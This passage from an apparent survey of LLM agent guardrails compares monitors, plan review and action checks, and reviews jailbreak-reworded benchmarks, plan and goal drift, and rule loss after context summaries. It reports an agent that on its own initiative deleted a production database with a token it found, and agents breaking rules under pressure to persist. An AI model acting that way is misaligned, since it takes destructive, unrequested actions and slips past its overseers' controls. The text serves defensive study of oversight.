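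The second test used 45 complete tasks, adapted from ones that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already do. The researchers kept the instructions unchanged but added something to the computer, such as extra files or protected settings, that made a shortcut unsafe. Every task could still be finished safely. The agent did worst when the hazard was overwriting or deleting something.

| Outcome | Without a guardrail | With Gemini as the guardrail |
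|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped by the guardrail | n/a | 4.4% |

The number of tasks completed unsafely fell from 17 to 15. The guardrail sent the agent back to find a safe solution in one unsafe run and stopped another, but it also stopped a safe run. It therefore gave almost no protection, despite its average accuracy of 80% on single actions. One reason is that the average includes many easy cases, while harmful runs depend on the few actions that are hard to judge.

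For the migration, these results mean that telling an LLM to "block unsafe actions" is a poor substitute for a specific test. A program can look up which applications are connected to the old database, so finding a second application doesn't depend on an LLM spotting it in a screenshot.

### Guardrails for household robots

Each of the studies above tested one placement or none. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared guardrails at different stages on the same simulated household robot. It used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe instructions that would cause harm such as a fire, an electric shock or poisoning. It also reworded the unsafe instructions using five known attack methods that make an LLM more likely to comply. An LLM, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, turned each instruction into a sequence of basic actions.

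The guardrails worked at three stages. At the perception stage, a guardrail read the instruction, and sometimes the camera image, before a plan existed. At the planning stage, it read the complete plan, so it was a plan review. At the control stage, it checked each action just before it ran. None of them was a condition monitor.

Six guardrails took part:

- **Llama Guard 3 Vision** is a trained safety classifier. The researchers tested it at the perception and planning stages.
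- **EmbGuard**, also a trained classifier, comes from Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EmbGuard*. They trained it on pairs of a scene and an action, because watering a plant is dangerous if a power strip lies below it and safe if not. It too worked at the perception and planning stages.
- **MADRA** has several LLM agents debate the instruction at the perception stage.
- **RoboGuard** uses an LLM to turn safety rules into temporal logic for the current scene, then tests the plan against them. If the plan fails, it asks for a new one.
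- **AgentSpec**, which another group built, applies fixed rules to each action.
- **RoboSafe** has an LLM reason about each action and tests safety conditions against the state of the simulator. It can also make the robot replan.

The next table covers the versions that read only text. "Missed" is the share of unsafe tasks in which the guardrail never intervened, and "harm" is the share in which the harmful result occurred. False alarms are safe instructions that the guardrail stopped.

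| Guardrail | Stage | Missed (GPT-4o) | Harm (GPT-4o) | Missed (DeepSeek) | Harm (DeepSeek) | False alarms (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | – | 41.9% | – |
| Llama Guard | Perception | 40.0% | 20.1% | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EmbGuard | Perception | 33.1% | 19.7% | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | Perception | 22.1% | 13.4% | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard | Planning | 44.4% | 21.2% | 48.3% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
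| EmbGuard | Planning | 38.0% | 19.6% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| RoboGuard | Planning | 82.1% | 23.9% | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Control | 80.5% | 35.6% | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe | Control | 7.2% | 5.8% | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

The experiment cannot separate the effect of a guardrail's stage from the effect of its method, because no guardrail ran at both the planning and the control stage. RoboSafe appears to be the best defence by a wide margin, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its position at the control stage. But AgentSpec works at the same stage and allowed more harm than any other guardrail in the table. AgentSpec matches actions against hand-written rules, while RoboSafe uses an LLM to judge every action.

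RoboSafe also stopped most tasks, whether safe or unsafe. With GPT-4o as the planner, it intervened in 92.8% of the unsafe tasks and 91.0% of the safe ones. With DeepSeek, the figures were 77.5% and 74.9%. Because it intervened almost as often in safe tasks as in unsafe ones, its low rate of harm mostly reflects how seldom the robot finished a task. Llama Guard at the perception stage missed far more unsafe tasks, but it was much better at distinguishing them from safe ones. With GPT-4o, it stopped 60% of the unsafe tasks and 2.7% of the safe ones.

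False alarms reduced the share of safe tasks that the robot completed. Without a guardrail, the GPT-4o robot completed 64.8% of safe tasks. It completed 63.8% with AgentSpec, which raised false alarms on 3.4% of those tasks. Completion was 53.0% with plan review by Llama Guard, 45.8% with plan review by EmbGuard, and 11.3% with RoboSafe.

RoboGuard's results are harder to explain. With DeepSeek, it intervened in only 7.3% of the unsafe tasks, yet the rate of harm fell by 18 percentage points. With GPT-4o, it intervened in 18% and harm fell by 24 points. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to ask for a new plan, but replanning cannot prevent harm in tasks where the guardrail never intervened. Something else must account for part of the reduction, perhaps a difference in how the planner behaved when RoboGuard was attached.

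Only Llama Guard and EmbGuard let us compare stages with the method held constant. Both missed slightly more unsafe tasks when they read the plan than when they read the instruction, and both raised more false alarms. Llama Guard's false alarm rate with GPT-4o rose especially sharply, from 2.7% to 21.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look risky out of context. These results count against giving a whole plan to a small classifier, but not against plan review in general, because EmbGuard was trained to judge one action in one scene and neither classifier steps through a plan as a validator does.

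The type of hazard also favoured the early checks. The danger in the unsafe tasks came from what the instruction asked for, so the evidence existed before the robot had a plan, even where an attack disguised it. A guardrail at the control stage could gain little from new information about the scene. A comparison using hazards like the dirty plate in the cabinet might rank the stages differently.

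The classifiers missed more hazards in every comparison when they received the camera image as well as the text. EmbGuard's misses at the perception stage rose from 33.1% to 64.1% with GPT-4o, even though its designers had trained it to use images. False alarms fell, dropping from 31.1% to 19.4% at the planning stage. One explanation the researchers offer is that a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes the whole request look harmless.

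The guardrails also differed in how much they delayed the robot. These figures are for safe tasks with GPT-4o:

| Guardrail | Time spent checking, per task | Total time, compared with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 0.00 seconds | 1.03 times |
| Llama Guard and EmbGuard, all versions | 0.12 to 0.60 seconds | 0.96 to 1.15 times |
| RoboGuard | 7.59 seconds | 2.77 times |
| MADRA | 9.72 seconds | 2.67 times |
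| RoboSafe | 22.81 seconds | 4.45 times |

The total time includes tasks that the guardrail stopped early, so its ratio to the time without a guardrail can fall below 1. With DeepSeek, RoboSafe took 20.4 times as long as no guardrail, and RoboGuard took 15.05 times as long. The main cause of delay was using a general LLM for the check, regardless of the stage at which the check ran.

For unsafe tasks, the stage at which a guardrail ran affected how soon it could stop the robot. Llama Guard at the perception stage needed 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot spent on the same task. At the planning stage, it needed 30% to 88%, because it had to wait for the plan. AgentSpec needed 51% to 115%, and by then the robot had already carried out some of its actions.

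AgentSpec intervened in about 20% of the unsafe tasks here, a far smaller share than in its designers' own tests on unsafe code. This is consistent with the limits of written rules, which can catch only the hazards their writers thought of. There are many ways to start a fire in a home, but far fewer dangerous operations in a database migration, so rules are better suited to migrations.

### The deletion of the PocketOS database

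In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts of the deletion, so we can test the hazard table on a real accident.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential did not match. According to Crane, it decided by itself to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

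The agent then sent Railway one request, and within nine seconds the volume that held the company's production data was deleted. Railway kept its backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and Crane was left with a backup that was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as April 24. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed the following Monday that the data had been recovered.

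A review of the plan would probably have missed the hazard. The agent chose to delete the volume only after it found the mismatch, so a plan for the staging job would not have included a deletion. For the same reason, holding the agent to that plan could have prevented the accident, but only if the restriction covered shell commands. Removing a "delete" tool would not have stopped the agent from sending a web request with a token it had found.

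An action check had the best chance. The request named the operation, *volumeDelete*, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, which was enough reason to hold the request and ask the user. The check would not have needed to know that the volume contained production data. To find that out, it would have had to query Railway about what the volume was for, because the request identified it only by a string of letters and numbers.

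PocketOS and Cursor both had rules, but they were part of the model's instructions. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An LLM's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Still, the accident shows that an instruction in a prompt is not a guardrail, because nothing outside the model enforced it.

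Railway could have run the action check itself. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that deletions on the company's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours and users could undo them, while the same request through the API took effect at once. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do, whereas Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating a token did not make the choice clear.

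Condition monitoring of the production data would not have prevented its loss. The staging job did not rely on that data, so regression would not have put it on the list of facts to watch. A separate monitor on the production database could have reported the loss only after the nine seconds were over. But the mismatched credential was also a failed condition. If the agent had been required to submit a new plan for review at that point, the reviewer would have seen that it intended to delete a volume.

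The loss of the backups belongs in the last row of the hazard table. If PocketOS had enforced the rule G (delete → B), which allows a deletion only if a backup exists, the guardrail would have found a backup and allowed the request. Crane quotes the missing fact from Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." An engineer who knew this could have required a backup on a different volume.

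Railway has since changed the API so that deletions through it also wait 48 hours, and it now delays deleting backups too. This gives customers time to recover their data even if no check detects the hazard.

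## How long an approved plan stays valid

Once the PocketOS agent decided to delete a volume, an approval of its staging job would no longer have covered what it was doing.

An approval can stop applying for three reasons. The world may change, for example if the clean-up job removes the backup during the copying. The agent may learn something that was true all along, such as that a second application uses the old database. Or the agent may deviate from the plan without telling anyone, perhaps by deleting the old database before the switch because the disk is nearly full.

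A departure from the approved plan is drift only if the agent doesn't announce it. If the agent reports the second application and submits a new plan that moves both, it is no longer following the approved plan, but the reviewer knows about the change and can refuse it.

Drift is harder to define for an agent that has a goal but no written plan. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have no agreed criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives. An approved plan supplies a criterion, because a guardrail can compare each action with the plan. This comparison finds departures, which may be harmless, but misses harm caused by following the plan after the world has changed.

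### The chance that something breaks

Suppose each step has the same independent chance q of breaking a condition that the rest of the plan needs. A plan of n steps gets through without a break with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one break is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Steps | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
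| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

If q is 1%, a plan with 69 or more steps is more likely than not to break. Checking during execution limits how long a break goes unnoticed, though it doesn't make breaks less likely. If a monitor tests every condition every ten steps, the chance that something has broken since the last test is at most 9.6%, however long the plan is.

Real plans do not satisfy the assumption that steps are equal and independent, partly because their steps differ in length. If the backup has a 1% chance of disappearing in any hour, it has a 5.9% chance of disappearing during the six-hour copy, but almost no chance during a switch that takes a few seconds.

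The number of conditions also changes as the plan runs. In the migration, it grows from none before the backup to three before the deletion, so more can go wrong as the agent approaches the one action it cannot undo.

Breaks can also share a cause, such as a storage failure that destroys both the backup and the new copy. Suppose half of all runs have no risk and the other half have a 2% risk per step. The average is still 1%, but only 31.8% of 50-step plans break, because the breaks all fall in the risky half. The formula also leaves out recovery, so a brief storage outage counts as a break even if it ends hours before the deletion. It includes only written conditions, so a plan with a missing safety rule looks more durable than it is.

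### How often an agent should reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied how firmly an agent should stick to its plan while the world changes. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. The agent scores points by choosing a hole, planning a route and reaching it before it disappears.

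Experiments have compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before they think again, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The results showed that commitment can be beneficial, because a committed agent misses some better options but saves the time it would have spent looking for them.

Schut and Wooldridge reported a more detailed comparison in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001). Their agents worked on a grid 20 squares wide, and planning took zero, one, two or four units of time. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved.

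When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28. When making a plan took four units of time, the cautious agent's performance dropped most, because it made a new plan after every step.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. It keeps walking as long as:

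distance to its hole < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes

When the average distance is 10 squares and two new holes have probably appeared since the agent last reconsidered its goal, it continues only if its own hole is less than 5 squares away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both of the others at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but moved much less. It also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, because more can change while the agent is planning.

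A larger experiment produced partly different results for cautious agents. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. The advantage was greatest at moderate rates. An agent in a slow world has plenty of time to think, so thinking less gains it little, while an agent in a fast world can complete only a few tasks and loses more with each opportunity it ignores. Pollack also found that increasing commitment beyond a certain level brought no further benefit.

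The cautious agent's success in fast-changing worlds thus depended on planning that took no time. Checking whether a backup file exists is close to that case, since it takes far less time than making a new plan. An agent can therefore check its conditions often even when replanning that often would take too long.

Every mistake in Tileworld is also scored as a small loss. A bold agent that walks to a vanished hole can choose another, but a company that deletes its database after losing the backup can't recover the data. Checking again just before an irreversible action is worthwhile because the possible loss is large, and these experiments did not vary the size of the loss.

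### The gap between checking a fact and using it

Even a check just before the deletion leaves a short interval in which the backup can disappear. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem: a program tests a condition, something changes it, and the program acts as if it still held. The gap can be longer for an LLM agent because the model may spend time processing the result of one tool call before it makes the next.

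Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of such gaps from AgentDojo's tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They removed tasks that involved prompt injection or fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They found 56 in which one call reads something and a later call depends on it not having changed.

They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o, now an old model:

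- **Rewriting the request** to discourage the agent from relying on old information reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Most requests were too specific to leave the agent much choice.
- **Monitoring pairs of calls** meant asking GPT-4o which pairs of tools could create a gap, then halting the agent when it was about to complete such a pair. This detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans. The monitor relied on tool descriptions and had no information about the user's request.
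- **Fusing two tools into one** removed the LLM's reading time between the calls. In the messaging tasks, the average gap shrank from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to five, which could easily be chance. The 12% must also come from a different count than the 55 vulnerable plans, since 55 of 66 is 83%. A vulnerability here means an opportunity for interference, whether or not any occurs.

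The more convincing result is the shorter gap, which fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds in the combined test. If customers change their records once a minute on average, at random times, the chance of a change within the gap falls from 2.9% to 0.13%. An attacker who can time a change is harder to stop, because even a very short gap may be long enough.

To close the gap completely, the system that holds the data has to prevent changes between the check and the action. Operating systems do this with locks, or with a single operation that combines the check and the action. In the migration, the pause on customer changes works as a lock if it begins before the agent compares the two databases and lasts until the switch. The backup needs its own lock, because pausing customer changes does not stop a clean-up job.

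### Whether agents follow their plans

A plan can also fail because the agent doesn't follow it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets an LLM repair reported bugs in real software. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The plan is part of the LLM's instructions, but nothing enforces it.

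The researchers gave four LLMs eight versions of these instructions. One contained no plan, others added, removed or reordered phases, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps. They scored each run on three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that the agent began in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
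- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any other kinds of phase the agent added.

The overall score is (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3), and 1 means perfect compliance.

This score does not measure safety. If the migration agent skips the backup but completes the other three steps in order, its coverage and order are both 3/4 and its fidelity is 1, which gives 0.83. If it completes all four steps and also deletes another team's database, it scores 0.93. Liu and colleagues advise against maximising compliance.

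The LLMs departed from the standard plan in different ways. The scores below come from the runs with reminders:

| LLM | Score, bugs solved | Score, bugs not solved | Usual departure from the standard plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 | Adds work, such as running existing tests |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | Omits phases or changes their order |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | Skips reproducing the bug, especially on easy ones |
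| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 | Omits phases or changes their order |

Reminders improved compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three, but all four LLMs solved more bugs. The reminders seem to have helped partly by bringing agents back from side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders.

Some departures from the plan came from habits the LLMs acquired in training. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent will skip a step just because the approved plan omits it.

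Departing from the plan sometimes helped. GPT-5 mini skipped the reproduction phase mostly on easy bugs, where the bug report often already gave the problem's location. Each LLM also solved 4 to 16 bugs only when it had no plan, not counting bugs whose outcome varied between repeated runs. With the plan, the agent wrote a faulty test for these bugs and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug, though it may have remembered the fix from training data. Still, all four LLMs solved fewer bugs overall without the plan, and a plan with a phase missing hurt performance more than having no plan.

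Oota and colleagues studied plans that the agents had written themselves. They used a stricter test, in which a run keeps to its plan only if a program can match every declared step it is able to score to the agent's actions, in the declared order. The agent may do other things in between. Plans that nothing enforced rarely survived once they were longer than a few steps, as these results for Qwen3.6-35B show:

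| Benchmark | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (websites) | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 66.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The validity formula describes part of this decline well. If the agent had a constant 23% chance of departing from the plan at each step, about 31% of plans with 4 or 5 steps would survive, 18% of those with 6 or 7, and 10% of those with 8 to 10, which is close to the Mind2Web row. The ALFWorld plans failed much faster than any constant rate would predict. Longer plans may also belong to harder tasks, so length may not be the cause.

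The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human judges was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.35.

Oota and colleagues also tested executors that enforce a plan. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an executor that followed a fixed plan without revising it completed 55.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48.0% when the agent could depart from its plan. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the fixed plan completed only 37.2%, compared with 47.2%. Letting the agent depart from its plan seems to have helped on the websites, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

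The best result on ALFWorld, 91.8%, came from an executor that carried out several candidate plans and kept the most promising run. A company can do that in a simulator, but not with an irreversible action such as deleting its old database. Neither this study nor that of Liu and colleagues counted harmful actions, so they show how often agents depart from their plans but little about how dangerous that is.

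### Goal drift in long runs

An agent may also lose sight of the goal behind the plan. In 2025, Arike and colleagues found such drift in LLM agents that managed investments in a simulated stock market. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. No investment served both aims. The researchers measured drift at each step as:

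drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in low-emission stocks) ÷ total budget

Drift is 0 when an agent invests its whole budget for profit and 1 when it invests its whole budget to cut emissions. If it invests 80% for profit and 20% to cut emissions, drift is 0.2.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B drifted little or not at all. GPT-4o-mini's drift is therefore poor evidence about how current agents behave under this kind of pressure.

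The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a 30-step run by GPT-4o-mini and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to the goal consistently, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the instructions were explicit that the goal applied to stocks the agent already held. Unclear instructions may also have contributed to some of the other failures.

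In another test, the agent had to reduce emissions until it reached a threshold and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first 32 steps and ten more after the switch, then a newer model took over for another ten. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. A company that replaces one agent with another halfway through a migration could reduce this risk by giving the new agent the approved plan and a fresh check of the databases, but not the old agent's full history.

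Drift can build up within a single run. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and repeated each experiment ten times. A standing instruction favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite. With GPT-5 mini, violations of the instruction to favour speed rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the same instruction.

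The chance of a departure is clearly not constant in this case, although the validity formula assumes it is. But the agent met more hostile comments as it worked, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a long run from the effect of accumulated pressure.

GPT-5 mini and Haiku usually drifted towards security and privacy rather than away from them. In the speed experiment, GPT-5 mini broke its instructions by repeating a security check it had been told to skip. A guardrail that checked only for departures from instructions would have flagged that. Grok sometimes drifted the other way, which is more worrying, by exporting personal records without anonymising them.

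### Rules that drop out of the agent's context

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift that a single score would combine. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the LLM reads at later steps. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the LLM no longer connects it to the right object. For example, a migration agent might still have the instruction to delete "the old database" but apply it to the wrong one. An action check on the database name could catch that mistake. Correcting commitment drift requires putting the missing goal or rule back into the LLM's input.

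When the record of a long run becomes too large for the LLM to read, the agent software often replaces the older part with a summary, which can leave out a rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how this affects rules such as a ban on emails to outside addresses. The agent received a rule, did a series of harmless tasks and then got a request that would break it.

The experiment covered nine tasks and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. No model broke the rule when it was visible. After one summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs on average. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude and 0% for GLM-5.1.

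The missing rule, not the length of the run, caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it read a long, unsummarised history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed it from a summary, and never when Chen put it back. GLM-5.1's good result in the main test came from its own summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rule in 53% of runs.

Summaries mostly increased violations of rules that an LLM could not have learned in training. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for widely shared norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. "Keep the backup until Friday" is a company rule, so it belongs to the group with the larger increase.

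When the software put the rule back in full after every summary, which added about 47 tokens (a few dozen words), violations fell to zero. Rules in the system message, which the software does not summarise, also survived. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones preserved more of the rules, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for agents in everyday use. A guardrail that stores the rule outside the LLM's context does not lose it when the context is summarised.

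### Agents that keep going

Long tasks also fail because agents stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of valid items and had a program count them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks. With 100 items, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition.

Developers counter this by training or instructing agents to persist until the task is complete, which can make them more willing to break rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from November, measured the effect on 12 models:

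| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Violation rates varied widely around these averages. For rules in documents, six models had rates of 50% to 66% even without persistence, while the other six had rates of 0.5% to 6.2%. With persistence, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The choice of model and the place where the agent found the rule both mattered more than persistence. A company that keeps its migration rules in a handbook would benefit from repeating them in the request.

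An agent is under the most pressure to break a rule when it cannot finish the task otherwise. Suppose the new server runs out of space during the copying, and the only way to make room is to delete files that the agent must keep. The agent should stop and report the problem. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested tasks that were impossible under the rules. Instructions to persist raised violations from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. Violations were less common when the user asked questions during the run, but not when the user stayed quiet. An added prompt also reduced violations, but by less than a user who asked questions.

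## What checking costs in computation, delay and attention

A user who asks questions during a run can help keep an agent within its rules, but doing so takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Automatic checks use computation and make the agent wait for a result. A company therefore has to decide which checks are worth running, rather than testing every fact before every action.

### When a fact is worth checking

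Craig Boutilier treats this as a decision problem in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*. In one example, a driver plans to go from A to C by way of B, but the road from B to C may become impassable. The driver can pay for a report on the road before leaving A or before leaving B, or pay nothing and perhaps run into the blockage. The value of a report is:

p × (v_alt − v_fail)

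Here p is the probability that the road is blocked, v_alt is the value of the best alternative from the driver's current position, and v_fail is the value of carrying on, meeting the blockage and recovering from it. The report is worth buying if this amount exceeds its cost.

At the 1% hourly risk used earlier, the migration's backup has a 5.85% chance of disappearing during the six-hour copy. Suppose deleting the old database without a backup would cost the company $10,000 on average, while waiting for a new backup would cost $200. The most reliable check is to restore the backup on a spare server, which costs $20. Just before the deletion, this check is worth 0.0585 × (10,000 − 200), or about $573, far more than it costs, so the company should run it.

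A second test restore halfway through the copying would cost $20 but save only about $6 on average. There is a 3% chance that the backup is gone by then, and finding out early saves only the $200 cost of the wait, because the later check would prevent the deletion anyway. But looking up whether the file exists costs a fraction of a cent, so the agent can do that throughout the copying and keep the full test for the end.

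The value of one check depends on which checks will follow it, which makes the general problem hard. Boutilier's full model also allows for mistaken reports and for facts that become true again, such as a road that reopens. It is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions when the state of the world is uncertain. With n preconditions, there are 2ⁿ states and up to 2ⁿ combinations of facts to check at each step.

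Boutilier calls this model "wildly intractable". On a 550 MHz computer, solving it exactly for a three-step plan took about 2.7 hours. For another three-step plan, the program was still running after 21 hours when Boutilier stopped it.

The practical alternative is to solve a small problem for each precondition, as if no other could fail. During execution, the agent checks a precondition whenever its solution calls for a check, and abandons the plan if any solution calls for that. This method took 5.78 seconds for the first plan. Over 1,331 combinations of starting probabilities, the result was on average within 5% of the best possible value, and at worst 16.6% below it. A refinement that allows for several possible failures at once reduced the worst shortfall to 14.2%. A 400-step plan took about four hours.

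These error figures come from the only plan that Boutilier could solve exactly. Every decision was optimal when each precondition had at least a 90% chance of holding. An agent would rarely start a plan with worse odds, so the figures are encouraging for ordinary use.

Supplying the numbers is harder. The model requires the probability of each failure and, like the validity formula, assumes that failures are independent. It also requires a numerical value for harm. If the company assigns value only to completing the migration, the model counts no loss when a backup is left in a public folder, so it assigns no value to checking who can read the folder.

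### How false alarms add up

Checks can also stop safe runs, and the chance of this grows with the number of checks, just as the chance of a broken condition grows with the length of a plan. If each check has an independent probability f of raising a false alarm, n checks interrupt a share 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of safe runs.

If each check has a 1% false alarm rate, a single plan review interrupts 1% of safe runs, while 20 action checks interrupt 18.2%. To match the plan review, each action check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

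A condition monitor may run many more tests than that. If it checks for the backup every five minutes, it runs 72 tests during the copying, and with a 1% false-alarm rate per test it would raise a false alarm in 51.5% of safe runs. Waiting for two failed tests in a row reduces this to about 0.7% and delays detection of a real loss by only five minutes. But this depends on the errors being independent, and a ten-minute storage outage could make two tests in a row fail.

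False alarms from action checks are probably not independent either. A guardrail that wrongly flags one command will probably flag similar ones, so its false alarms may be concentrated in fewer runs than the formula predicts. A plan reviewer's false alarm rate may also be higher than 1%, because a 20-step plan gives the reviewer 20 chances to object.

The disruption a false alarm causes depends on when it comes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects the migration plan interrupts no work, because none has started. But if a guardrail wrongly stops the agent just before the switch, with customer changes paused, customers have to wait while somebody investigates.

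Developers can reduce the total by checking fewer actions. Codex Auto-review does this by sending its reviewer only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. If 2 of the 20 actions need a check, a 1% false alarm rate interrupts 2% of safe runs.

### Delay and computation

Until recently, developers had little information about how long checks take. Dantas and colleagues compared six systems that enforce rules on agents and found a reported time per check for only one, AgentSpec, whose hand-written rules take milliseconds each. None of the 38 studies in the review reported how much longer checking made a whole task.

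Several newer studies give figures. Zheng and colleagues timed StepGuard, their small trained checker. *Safety Sentry* (2026) tested a checker that gives a reason for each verdict and can ask the user a question. The guardrail in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) sends feedback to the agent, which may revise its action. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system.

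| Checker | Added time | Compared with the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 0.60 seconds per call | 7% of total task time |
| *Safety Sentry* | 1.57 seconds per step | 42% of the agent's own time per step |
| *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | 5.10 seconds per step | Average step rises from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds |
| *AgentBouncer* | 48 seconds per coding task | Task time rises by 79% |

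The researchers used different agents and computers, so the table is not a ranking. The third figure also includes the time the agent spent thinking again after feedback. A checker can be much faster if it explains less. Llama Guard, which returned only a label, took 0.15 seconds per step in the *Safety Sentry* tests.

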